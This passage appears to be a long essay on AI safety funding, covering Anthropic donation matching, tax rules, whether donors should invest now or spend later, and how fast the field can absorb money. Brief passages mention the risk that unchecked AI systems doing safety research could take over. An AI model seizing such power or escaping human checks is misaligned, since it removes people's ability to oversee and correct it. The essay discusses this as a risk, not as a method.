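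The company match could create a more direct conflict of interest if charities have to wait before selling the matching shares. While holding them, a charity that reviewed Anthropic's safety work would lose money if its harsh report lowered the share price. An employee could avoid this by giving her shares to a donor-advised fund, which would sell them and grant the charity cash, though METR would still have to refuse the money.

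Groups that decline the new money may need more from other donors. If rival organisations use Anthropic donations to double salaries, METR will have to pay more to keep its researchers, while its pool of donors stays the same. An independent donor's gift to METR could then become more valuable as the field gets richer. This is the reverse of Kaufman's example and a good reason to keep some money for later.

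### Why matched money favours charities over politics

Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but these charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby without limit and do some election work, but their donors get no deduction. Anthropic matches only gifts to charities.

The deduction and the match together make a large difference. A commenter on Kaufman's post who had worked on the 2025 tax law explained that donors in the top bracket now get back 35 cents in federal tax for each dollar they deduct, so a $1 gift to charity costs them 65 cents. The table shows how much each kind of group receives for every dollar a gift costs the donor after any deduction. It leaves out state taxes, capital gains tax and the yearly limits on deductions.

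| Donor | A charity receives | A political group receives |
|---|---|---|
| Early Anthropic employee, matched 3 to 1 | $6.15 | $1 |
| Newer Anthropic employee, matched 1 to 1 | $3.08 | $1 |
| Other donor in the top tax bracket | $1.54 | $1 |
| Donor who gets no deduction | $1 | $1 |

An early employee should choose the political group only if she thinks it does more than six times as much good per dollar. A teacher who gets no deduction gives up nothing by choosing it. Money already in a donor-advised fund cannot go to a candidate. Many grantmakers fund only or mainly charities, so a reader of Barnes's post suggested that people who can give to 501(c)(4) groups may find better opportunities there.

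Anthropic's corporate giving leaves much of the same gap. Its Public Benefit Fund has ruled out political donations. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes AI safeguards, but bars the group from using the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Many people had expected the first $20 million to pay for midterm advertisements, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*.

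Individuals can fill some of this gap, and legal limits on direct gifts to candidates keep the largest donors from crowding them out. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election. Kaufman gave that amount in March to Manny Rutinel, a candidate in Colorado, and he now prioritizes political donations. By then, Anthropic's employees had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting Rutinel and three other candidates who favour AI regulation, about as much as 57 people giving the maximum.

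The cap does not cover super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums to campaign independently of candidates, and voters can find it hard to tell who funds them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises the safety side for routing money through a 501(c)(4), which can hide who gave it. Secrecy seems particularly unwise for a movement that demands openness from AI companies. If voters later learned that Anthropic's shareholders had paid for a campaign on AI rules, they might dismiss it as lobbying for the company.

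### Advice for different donors

A small independent donor can do the most good where richer donors cannot easily give. She could support a watchdog that refuses money from AI companies' staff, give to candidates up to the legal limit, and fund a campaign to pause AI if she agrees with its aims. She should time these gifts by elections and by how close a group is to shutting down, more than by when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. Before giving to a mainstream research group, she should ask what it would do with $20,000 now that it could not do in 2028. Hiring someone who will train the next five researchers is a good answer. She should also keep some savings outside AI shares, because other early donors may have little money left.

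An Anthropic employee should almost always start with gifts the company will match, and she can make political donations from her salary. She should check each group's rules before promising anything. To guard against bias, she could let someone with no AI shares choose where a fixed part of the money goes. If an early employee gave $1 million, ten percent of the matched total would nearly cover PauseAI US's yearly budget. Most of her shares stay locked until spring 2027, but she can choose grantees over the winter and tell them roughly what to expect, as long as she warns them not to spend the money yet.

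A large foundation can pay for growth that small donors can't, and should start with groups that Anthropic's donors are likely to support later. It can then reduce its share of those budgets on a schedule it announces in advance, and use the freed money for long grants to groups that cannot or will not take the new donations. The foundation should keep enough in reserve to support its main grantees through a bad year, since it may be the only funder able to. Publishing a list of the kinds of work it has decided not to fund, with its reasons, would also help. Elmore spent years arguing about Open Philanthropy's motives, and a one-page explanation of its refusal would have taught other donors more than that argument did.

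## The case for investing now and spending later

Kaufman's case for giving early assumes that savings grow at ordinary rates. A donor who expects AI shares to rise tenfold before AI transforms the world could instead decide to invest now and spend a far larger sum when it can do the most good. William MacAskill, now at the research group Forethought, makes this argument to large donors. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times, which the market does not seem to expect. They make the case that donors should wait to spend most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most AI research themselves.

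Forethought shared a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of her charitable money before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30% to 50% would be better. For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million, and 30% to 50% is $3 billion to $5 billion. MacAskill would still fund the best current opportunities, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because today's best projects have room for all the money a small donor can give.

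### Where a 400-fold return would come from

The July 2026 tally that put this year's AI safety giving at $1.6 billion also included the most optimistic estimate of returns. Its author measures returns by a donor's share of global wealth, because other people will get richer too. AI companies now make up about 4% of global wealth. If that rises to 60% by the time superintelligence arrives, after allowing for the new shares companies issue, an average AI investment will multiply its owner's share by 15. Anthropic might go from just under 0.3% of global wealth to 13%. If new shares halve each existing holder's stake, that holder's share of global wealth would grow about 22 times.

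The author thinks a donor who chooses investments very well, borrows to buy more of them and pays no tax could grow their money 400-fold. Hedge fund fees might halve that. Going from 15-fold to 400-fold requires skill and borrowing to contribute another factor of 27, and the author admits not having justified the number. The main evidence is that two AI-focused hedge funds have recently grown about fivefold a year. One reader replied that one of the funds seemed to have grown much more slowly, and that neither could sustain that rate because the best investments can absorb only a limited amount of money.

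The source's figures show how tight that limit is. The 7% of Anthropic that might fund good AI safety work is about 0.02% of global wealth. If it grew 400-fold, AI safety donors would own 8% of global wealth. A few skilled investors with small funds might conceivably achieve that growth, but the whole field could not.

Borrowing can also wipe out a donor's investment even if she is right that the shares will rise. Suppose she bought Anthropic shares at their opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, with two borrowed dollars for each of her own. When the price fell to $73.85 six days later, she would have lost all the money she put in, and in practice her lender would have sold the shares sooner. Eight days after that drop, the shares reached a record $122.18.

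Taxes matter less if the donor can defer them. Money that doubles every year is 256 times as large after eight years. A tax that takes a third of each year's gain reduces that to about 60 times, but a tax that takes a third of the total gain at the end leaves 171 times. The author suspects that ordinary tax planning may be nearly as good as paying no tax.

Seizure is harder to plan for, and the 400-fold estimate ignores it. If AI companies owned most of the world's wealth, voters would have a strong reason to demand a large part of it, so donors would be least likely to keep their returns in the futures where those returns are largest. Economists are already discussing the best way to tax and redistribute AI wealth, and Patel asks two of them about it in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*.

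### Funding every AI safety nonprofit for $7 billion

The same author calculates that $7 billion, invested today, could fund all AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives. Spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6 times a year, while the invested money doubles every year. A year from now spending will be running at $2.4 billion a year, but $1.2 billion set aside today will have grown enough to cover it. In today's money, each year therefore costs 80% as much as the year before, and even an endless series of such years has a finite cost:

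$1.5 billion ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) = $6.7 billion

Here ln is the natural logarithm, used because the formula treats spending as a steady flow. The final estimate is $7 billion, after a slight reduction because superintelligence will not take forever to arrive and an increase because spending may speed up.

The formula depends on the gap between two growth rates, so when they are close, a small change in either one changes the result a lot. If spending grew 1.9-fold each year, the formula would give $29 billion. If spending grew as fast as the investments, the cost would have no limit. The table shows how much donors would need today under different assumptions if spending lasts five years, ten years, or forever.

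| Spending grows each year by a factor of | Investments grow each year by a factor of | 5 years | 10 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2 | $4.5bn | $6.0bn | $6.7bn |
| 1.9 | 2 | $6.6bn | $12bn | $29bn |
| 2.85 | 2 | $21bn | $142bn | No limit |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | $8.9bn | $21bn | No limit |
| 1.6 | 1.07 | $24bn | $205bn | No limit |

For a donor who expects superintelligence within five years, the difference between growth of 1.6 and 1.9 hardly matters, and investment returns matter much more. If investments earn an ordinary 7% a year, five years of spending would cost $24 billion, and ten years would cost more than AI safety donors are ever likely to have.

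The author expects more than $100 billion, in today's money, to be available for AI safety philanthropy. Every figure in the five-year column is well below that. So the broader claim, that donors will have more money than nonprofits like today's need, looks fairly safe if timelines are short, but much less safe if AI takes ten years and AI shares do no better than the rest of the market.

### Buying AI researchers

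If nonprofits need only a small part of the money, donors have to find another use for the rest. The author would probably spend most of it on computing power during the intelligence explosion, mainly to run AI systems that do safety research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why this could use so much money. Once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. Hiring people at that scale is much harder. One very optimistic plan for hiring human safety researchers reaches $7 billion a year, but does so by paying 250 people between $10 million and $100 million each.

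This only works if someone is willing to sell donors the computing power. AI companies will want it most at the same time, because each extra chip could speed up their own research. A donor might sign a contract years ahead, but the supplier would be tempted to break it if the price had since multiplied.

The donor would also need access to strong models, but a company could keep its best systems for its own researchers and sell only older ones. That would normally be a nuisance, but during an intelligence explosion, research done with a six-month-old model might address dangers that no longer apply to the newest systems.

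The AI systems' work must also be trustworthy. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that finding a way to rely on AI output is a crucial step. Checking everything slows the research down, but if people stop checking, they may give the AI systems the power to take over. Money can pay for more checking, but people have to invent methods that work, and do much of that before the explosion starts.

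AI companies have a similar plan. They say they will move AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe, but according to 80,000 Hours, none had committed to a particular share as of October 2025. This makes the value of a donor's savings hard to estimate. If the companies used a fifth of their AI labour for safety, a few billion dollars from donors would add little. If competition led them to use almost none, donors might be paying for most of the world's safety research.

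The author concedes that donors may not be able to buy computing power, or to use it well if they can, and that few people have studied the question. Carol N objects on more basic grounds that waiting until AI is much better and then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to her like letting AI take over. She would rather expand the use of AI for good purposes while people still have some control. A donor who disagrees could still take part of her advice and pay some safety groups to run large teams of AI agents now. If those groups can't use $10 million of AI labour well in 2027, the donor would have reason to doubt that $10 billion could be used well later.

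### What donors would learn by waiting

Later donors should know more about which work matters. Forethought points out that researchers have publicly analysed some important dangers in depth only in the last few years, including the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize a country. A donor who had spent everything in 2018 would have had nothing left to fund work on these dangers.

But donors learn partly by giving. Carol N argues that grants made now let funders see what succeeded, and give organisations time to work out what to do and earn trust. She doubts that a funder can jump from giving small sums to giving huge ones and do it well. MacAskill has a related worry about his own argument, that good large-scale philanthropy may depend on lessons people can only learn one after another in the real world, however much AI labour they can buy. A commenter on Carol N's post adds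 that some projects, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, take time no matter how clever the planners are.

MacAskill allows for this by dividing a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending that will let the donor give more and better during the explosion. He thinks the third option will often be best. Carol N replies that the third option is much the same as ordinary giving, since most good grants today also build organisations and skills. If she is right, she and MacAskill disagree less about what to fund in 2027 than it seems from their percentages.

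Politics may be the area where waiting does the most harm. *We need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before November's midterm elections, argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not, because the 2026 campaigns would shape what candidates ran on two years later. Those elections are over, and money saved for later can't influence them, however much it grows. Carol N thinks wise leadership of the American government during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. The next presidential election is in 2028, before the end of the period in which MacAskill would have donors give only 5%.

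A donor who saves for years may also stop caring about the cause. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that she could irrevocably give her money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses why wealthy donors should consider leaving much of their giving to others. The more tightly a constitution binds the foundation to today's priorities, the less the foundation can use what people learn later. The best compromise would probably be a constitution that fixed the aim and left the methods open.

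### Money that arrives in the wrong future

High returns help only if they come in futures where money can still do good. Mowshowitz thinks they mostly won't. He expects that AI will have killed everyone, people will have lost control, or things will be going well. In the last case, he writes, money will be plentiful and "the points of highest leverage will be gone".

Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was an early investor in Anthropic, has defended investing in AI and giving the proceeds to AI safety. He says that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more when AI progresses faster. On this view, AI shares are a kind of insurance, since they pay most when the danger comes soonest. But other AI safety donors own AI shares too, so a donated dollar will also compete with the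 most money from other donors in those futures. Tallinn admits that his policy doesn't work well if AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell.

Shares in Anthropic are worse insurance than AI shares in general. If the company fails while AI keeps advancing, most of the money its founders and staff have pledged will disappear, and other funders will have to pay for work that Anthropic's donors would have covered. There will also be more good projects that nobody has funded yet. The July tally argues that a dollar will therefore do more good in that future, and advises shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can.

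That advice can make sense even if Anthropic is the better investment. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of growing 44-fold or becoming worthless, which averages out to the author's figure of 22-fold, while other AI investments grow 15-fold either way. The other investments do more good as long as a dollar is at least twice as useful when Anthropic fails as when it succeeds.

Owning AI shares also ties a donor to companies she may want to restrain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn, who did invest, says he also hesitated over signalling approval. A broad fund of chip makers and data centres weakens the tie to any one company, but its owner would still lose money if a law slowed the whole industry.

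Mowshowitz adds that investing in AI may speed up its development. This objection is stronger for backing a new company than for buying listed shares, because the money for listed shares goes to another investor.

### Whether short or long timelines offer more leverage

A donor who saves is betting that she will have time to spend the money. Forethought compares how much good a donor can do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and calls this her leverage. To decide what to prepare for, she has to multiply her leverage in each scenario by how likely she thinks it is.

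Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. This is a reply to the common argument that short timelines offer the most leverage because few others are preparing for them and the risk of takeover is higher. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a very good future, assuming no takeover, by multiplying four probabilities. Each cell below gives Taylor's figure first.

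| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Avoiding serious mistakes about values and failed bargains between groups | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
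| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

Forethought gives 14% for Taylor's last result, but her four figures multiply to 16%. Both Forethought and Taylor think 2035 is best. In the 2027 scenario, AI would improve so suddenly that a small group could more easily seize power, and by 2045 an authoritarian China would be more likely to lead. On these numbers, a donor has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she can reduce takeover risk by about 30% to 55% more than in the 2035 scenario.

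Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do that, because they can start work today. It doubts that funders can, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new groups have had time to grow. Anthropic's founders also face a lock-up that may not end until November 2027.

All of this comes from a rough research note, and Taylor and MacAskill say that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. The note also gives only qualified support to waiting. A donor who prepares for 2035 still has to start early on student programmes, support for junior politicians and AI safety groups in China, because these take years to produce results. Forethought adds that shares in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if timelines are short. Over a longer period, the market could crash or other companies could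 take the lead, so a donor with more time to save has less reason to expect her money to double every year.

MacAskill's other views make waiting more attractive to him than to most AI safety donors. Carol N explains in a comment under her post that he thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so improving them matters more than preventing extinction. Forethought tentatively advises people working to improve those futures to focus on timelines of ten years or more. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe does not have this reason to save.

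### Spending more while investing the rest

The author who hopes for 400-fold returns still thinks the field spends too little today. The author estimates that another $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits now would do as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. The same money, invested and spent later on AI labour, would match a 0.04-point cut, or perhaps 0.1 points if the donor invested unusually well. The author calls the figures for later spending very unstable, but on these numbers the next dollar should go to a nonprofit.

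That advantage would shrink as the field spent more. Under Carol N's share rule, yearly spending would have to rise from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion before saving for AI labour was equally good at the higher estimate, and to $6 billion at the lower one. Even if spending started at $6 billion and kept growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, the calculation that gave $7 billion would give $27 billion, leaving more than $70 billion of the expected $100 billion to invest.

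If all AI safety donors together had $100 billion, MacAskill's figure of 5% over the next three years would mean spending about $1.7 billion a year, roughly what the field receives now. Carol N's figure of 30% to 50% would mean $10 billion to $17 billion a year. The range of $2.4 billion to $6 billion lies between the two, closer to MacAskill's.

Until the lock-up ends, most of the extra spending would have to come from Good Ventures. The author lists waiting too long among the ways donors could waste the money, and a donor whose savings double every year will always have a reason to wait another year. Donors who save should therefore write down in advance what would make them start spending, such as the first AI system that can do a safety researcher's job at a price they can afford.

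## How fast the field can use more money

How fast the field can use more money well depends on its supply of researchers, people who can run organisations, grantmakers, computing power and worthwhile projects. More money can secure some of these within weeks, but others take years however much donors offer. The times in the table are rough guesses based on the examples that follow.

| What the field needs | Time to get more | How much money helps |
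|---|---|---|
| Newly trained researchers | One to three years | A lot, as long as there are mentors |
| Experienced researchers from companies and universities | Months | A lot, at high salaries |
| Managers and founders | Several years to train, months to recruit from outside | Somewhat |
| Grantmakers | Six to eighteen months | Little, because funders can already afford them |
| Computing power | Days to months | Almost completely, except for restricted models |
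| Projects worth doing | Weeks to years | Indirectly, by paying people to design them |

### Researchers

The best-known training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began as a side project of some people at Stanford. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security, according to Alexander Berger, quoted in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Probably few grants of that size have done as much for the field, but the growth took seven years. MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, so it could probably fill more places, but it would also need more mentors, and most people qualified to mentor have their own research to do.

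Hiring people who already know how to do research is faster. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute for mathematicians aims to hire 10 to 30 of them by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. If it reaches 100, it will have added as many researchers in a year as a large MATS cohort, though they will still have to learn which safety problems matter.

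Donors could also recruit from AI companies. An essay in The Counterfactual, a newsletter about AI safety funding, puts the pay of most senior machine learning researchers at these companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year and suggests that nonprofits match it. Hiring a hundred such researchers at $750,000 each would cost $75 million a year, less than 5% of what the field receives in 2026. The field would gain most from hiring people who now make AI more capable, and much less from hiring people who already work on safety at a company.

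According to the same essay, a few thousand people work on AI risk. If the number is 3,000, this year's $1.6 billion comes to about $530,000 per person. At that rate, spending $6.84 billion, Chuzeville's figure for 2028, would take nearly 13,000 people. The calculation is crude, because companies and governments pay some of the 3,000 and computing power lets each person use more money. But a field that doubled its staff every two years would not reach 13,000 people until about 2030.

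### People who can run organisations

Junior researchers need managers. In *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving until early 2026, wrote that people with perhaps six years of experience who can manage others and build teams are much scarcer than bright young generalists. He thought this was true throughout AI safety. Donors can fund the recruitment of experienced managers from other industries, but they can't shorten the years it takes junior staff to gain that experience.

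Resolution, the alignment research group that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small research nonprofit, so part of its growth takes people from other safety groups. Resolution acknowledged at its launch that the field was short of experienced researchers who could start new organisations and that it might make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so they could have fewer opportunities if their potential mentors join Resolution.

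Training programmes have mostly produced researchers. The Generator Residency, which trains people for jobs such as operations, communications and fundraising, planned only 15 to 30 places for its first cohort. An extra $10 million would probably do more there than at another research fellowship, if the organisers could find enough good teachers.

### Grantmakers

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If they had $1.6 billion a year to give, each would handle $27 million to $53 million on average. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough for a grant get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly.

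His former colleague Luke Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that when a strong candidate turns down the job, the team usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker and the money goes unspent for another year.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found this hard to reconcile with what he had seen. He could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they give millions to such groups. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that approach works.

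Muehlhauser replied that a good group can be short of money because it wants other funders, because its extra projects fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because it is waiting for staff to look at its request. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

The reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the shortage is partly a choice. A funder could clear some of its queue by checking renewals less thoroughly or paying outside experts to review them part-time, as government agencies do. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

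Grantmakers don't have to be senior. Muehlhauser says several people joined his team during or straight after university and moved a lot of money within 18 months, although each experienced manager can take on only a limited number of new people. Another commenter was angry that AI safety groups keep advertising a desperate need for people and then reject nearly everyone who applies. Both accounts could be accurate if a shortage of experienced staff limits hiring.

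Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from Coefficient Giving's own recruitment posts. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly concludes that much of the new money might take years to spend, but Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder. The shortage is probably real, since a funder has little reason to leave money unspent, but its size is uncertain.

New funders may also hire grantmakers from old ones, which spreads decisions among more funders without adding grantmakers. The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Hazell left Coefficient Giving for Astralis and that the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease. Software could eventually add more capacity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, Alexander asks experts to rate about 80 possible AI safety achievements,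 as part of an effort to model grantmaking and perhaps automate some of it.

### Computing power and projects

Computing power is the easiest part of the field to expand with money. If Resolution employed 80 people for two years, its $160 million would come to $1 million per person per year, so it can presumably pay high salaries and still buy a lot of computing power. Large teams of AI agents, which some donors are saving money to fund, could use far more computing power.

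However, money alone may not be enough to get access to the strongest models. Resolution expects some AI companies to withhold them from outside groups that lack good security, which is expensive for a small nonprofit. For research on models that anyone can download, Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), which is enough for a set of experiments but not a research programme.

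The field also needs worthwhile projects for its people and computers. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), admitted that limited staff had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. By May 2026 Muehlhauser could list dozens of projects he wanted someone to begin, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying international agreements, and more specialised auditors. Most of these lacked a founder, so the shortage of projects ready to start was partly due to a lack of people to lead them.

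By contrast, the essay in The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but mass media and politics can, because people in those industries already know how to spend that much. A blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion.

Being able to spend more money doesn't mean the field would spend it well, though. The essay's example is the AI Doc, a well-reviewed documentary that took $713,480 at US cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. A much bigger budget might have found it an audience, or might just have made it a more expensive failure. Political giving is also mainly an option for donors willing to forgo a tax deduction.

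### How quickly the next dollar loses value

In early 2026, the field was spending about $1 billion a year. By one estimate from that time, the remaining opportunities were several times worse than the average grant because funders had already taken the best ones. Doubling yearly spending would further cut the value of the next dollar by about half.

The two parts of the estimate are fairly consistent. Suppose every dollar does equal good up to some level of yearly spending, and after that the value of the next dollar halves each time spending doubles, as in Carol N's share rule. If, at $1 billion a year, the average dollar does four times as much good as the last one, the decline began at about $50 million a year, a level the field passed sometime between 2019 and 2023. On the same rule, the next dollar at $8 billion a year would do an eighth as much good as at $1 billion.

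The same author expected nearly $100 billion to become available for AI safety, around 30 times what safety organisations could use. This estimate assumes that donors earn extremely high investment returns, so that about $2 billion today would fund $1 billion a year for eight years. If the money earned nothing and the field spent $1.6 billion a year, eight years would cost $12.8 billion, and the available money would be about eight times that amount. If $40 billion became available, as another informed person guessed, it would be three times that amount.

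All of these figures are based on flat spending. If the field's spending instead grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, it would total about $112 billion over eight years and use up the whole $100 billion. But the field would have to spend $43 billion in the eighth year, which is hard to imagine without AI systems doing most of the work. The size of any surplus therefore depends mainly on how fast the field's capacity grows.

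The growth of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team is encouraging. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) reported that the team had tripled its staff in a year and raised its grants from $40 million to over $140 million. Mendel thought the mix of excellent and merely adequate grants had stayed about the same, even though, under the halving rule, spending 3.5 times as much should have cut the value of the last dollar by around 70%.

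One explanation is that new grantmakers brought expertise in new areas. A colleague said that without Jake Mendel the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else knew those areas as well. Returns may therefore fall steeply if the same few people have to spend more, but much more slowly if the number of knowledgeable grantmakers also grows. However, the team was judging its own recent grants in a post meant to attract applicants, and most of the research was too new to have succeeded or failed.

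### How Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving's faster approvals also apply to large grants. Resolution reports in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the money was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. This is a sensible way to fund a group that doesn't yet know how fast it can grow, because money it can't use stays with the funder.

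Renewals have grown too. Redwood Research's latest grant is about twice the $36.6 million it received in November 2025. Epoch AI's is more than double the support it received over the previous four years, and will roughly triple its capacity. With Resolution's grant, these commitments come to almost $300 million. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

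Large grants to familiar groups save staff time, since a funder can examine one $70 million budget much faster than seventy $1 million proposals. But total commitments can then rise quickly while the number of organisations able to use the money hardly changes. Coefficient Giving says it keeps finding projects above its funding bar. This is good evidence that the field can use more money, but weaker evidence about the quality of the next grant, because a funder with more money can lower its bar.

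Coefficient Giving is trying to increase the number of organisations through Project Tailwind. It offers new founders up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams. It also has talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for referring someone who becomes a founder. The project's page describes talented people as the bottleneck. Thirty new groups with $20 million each would use $600 million, so a few dozen good founders would greatly increase how much money the field can use.

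Mendel gives an example of a grantmaker helping someone become a founder. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million, and they founded Theorem, which works on proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. Gross and Agrawal say they would probably not have aimed so high otherwise. This is a single success that Mendel chose to share, but it makes Muehlhauser's case for spending staff time on founders more believable.

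Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff time for this more active work. People with good ideas but no contacts there may have lost their easiest way to seek its funding. Smaller funders can partly make up for this, since Manifund can approve grants within days and BlueDot makes fast grants to individuals and new projects.

### What rapid growth can cost

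Spending quickly gives grantmakers less time to spot mistakes. Mendel says his team will accept a slightly lower hiring standard to fill its vacancies, but fears lasting damage if it lowers the standard a lot. A bad grant can also do harm. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post urged care, citing Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thinks looks terrible in hindsight. More rigour might not have prevented that grant, since OpenAI later changed in ways few people predicted.

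Easy money can also attract people who care little about the work. In April 2022, several months before FTX failed, CitizenTen (2022) warned in *The vultures are circling* that people were boasting online about pretending to care about a cause to get grants. CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of chat groups devoted to gaming grant applications. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted that the claims rested on hearsay and anecdote and that the behaviour was not yet common.

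The essay's advice was mostly about what funders should avoid: giving up risky grants, testing applicants' loyalty to effective altruism, and refusing to fund young people. These warnings are fair, but they don't give funders a way to identify applicants who only want the money. Paying in stages would help, because those applicants would have to produce real work before getting the rest.

Ransohoff's forecast revived the worry in May 2026, when an Effective Altruism Forum user asked in *Maybe this will sound impolite* whether publicizing so much new giving would attract scammers. Hazell met people who tried to deceive him, but far fewer than he had expected. His experience is the better evidence, though he left before most of this year's growth and wouldn't know about any applicants who fooled him.

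Higher salaries are a more certain cost. Resolution pays well above normal nonprofit and university salaries because it competes with AI companies for researchers. If other groups had to raise pay too, a raise of $100,000 per person would cost $100 million a year for every 1,000 staff. That money is well spent when it attracts people who would otherwise have made AI more capable, but wasted when it moves someone from one safety group to another.

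Fast growth also tends to make a group depend on whoever can pay for it. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and Resolution plans to look for others once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works. If it struggles to show this, it might have 80 employees and no second funder. A new group could reduce this risk by asking two or three funders to split its first grant, though it would start more slowly.

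### Do donors overlook existing charities?

Talk of a shortage irritates some people who work in ordinary charities. One commenter on Ransohoff's essay objected that it treated charity as if nothing existed until technology workers built it. The United States has more than 1.5 million charities, and 88% of them spend less than $500,000 a year. $50 billion a year would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 each. The commenter also cited MacKenzie Scott, who gives charities large sums with few conditions, and said studies of her gifts had not found the wasteful spending that critics feared.

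This objection is strong for philanthropy as a whole, since a food bank can use more money without recruiting anyone from a technology company. It applies much less to technical AI safety, because very few of those 1.5 million charities could test a model for deception or study how to keep it under human control, and a $250,000 grant would not give the others that ability.

AI policy is in between. Privacy campaigners, parents' groups and trade unions know how to organise people and lobby legislators, and many already worry about AI. The essay in The Counterfactual suggests paying for the polling, media work and coalition-building that would connect them. Most of these groups care about surveillance, children or jobs, so only part of their work is likely to help a donor worried about losing control of AI. Still, paying an experienced lobbying group to add two AI specialists may be faster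 than starting a new group.

Alexander's five organisations are the clearest case of overlooked, or at least underused, capacity in AI safety. They already have staff, managers and a record that donors can check. An outside donor could ask such a group whether Coefficient Giving has declined to fund its expansion or hasn't had time to consider it. If Coefficient Giving hasn't had time, the donor's gift can save the group a long wait.

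### A training grant with and without the new money

If much more money is coming, people who can use it become more valuable. A donor can pay for training, new organisations or more grantmakers now, and other donors will later fund the work that these make possible. But if the new money does not arrive, the same grants will leave trained people without jobs and new organisations without income.

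Consider a $1 million grant to a training programme in early 2027. The figures below are illustrative:

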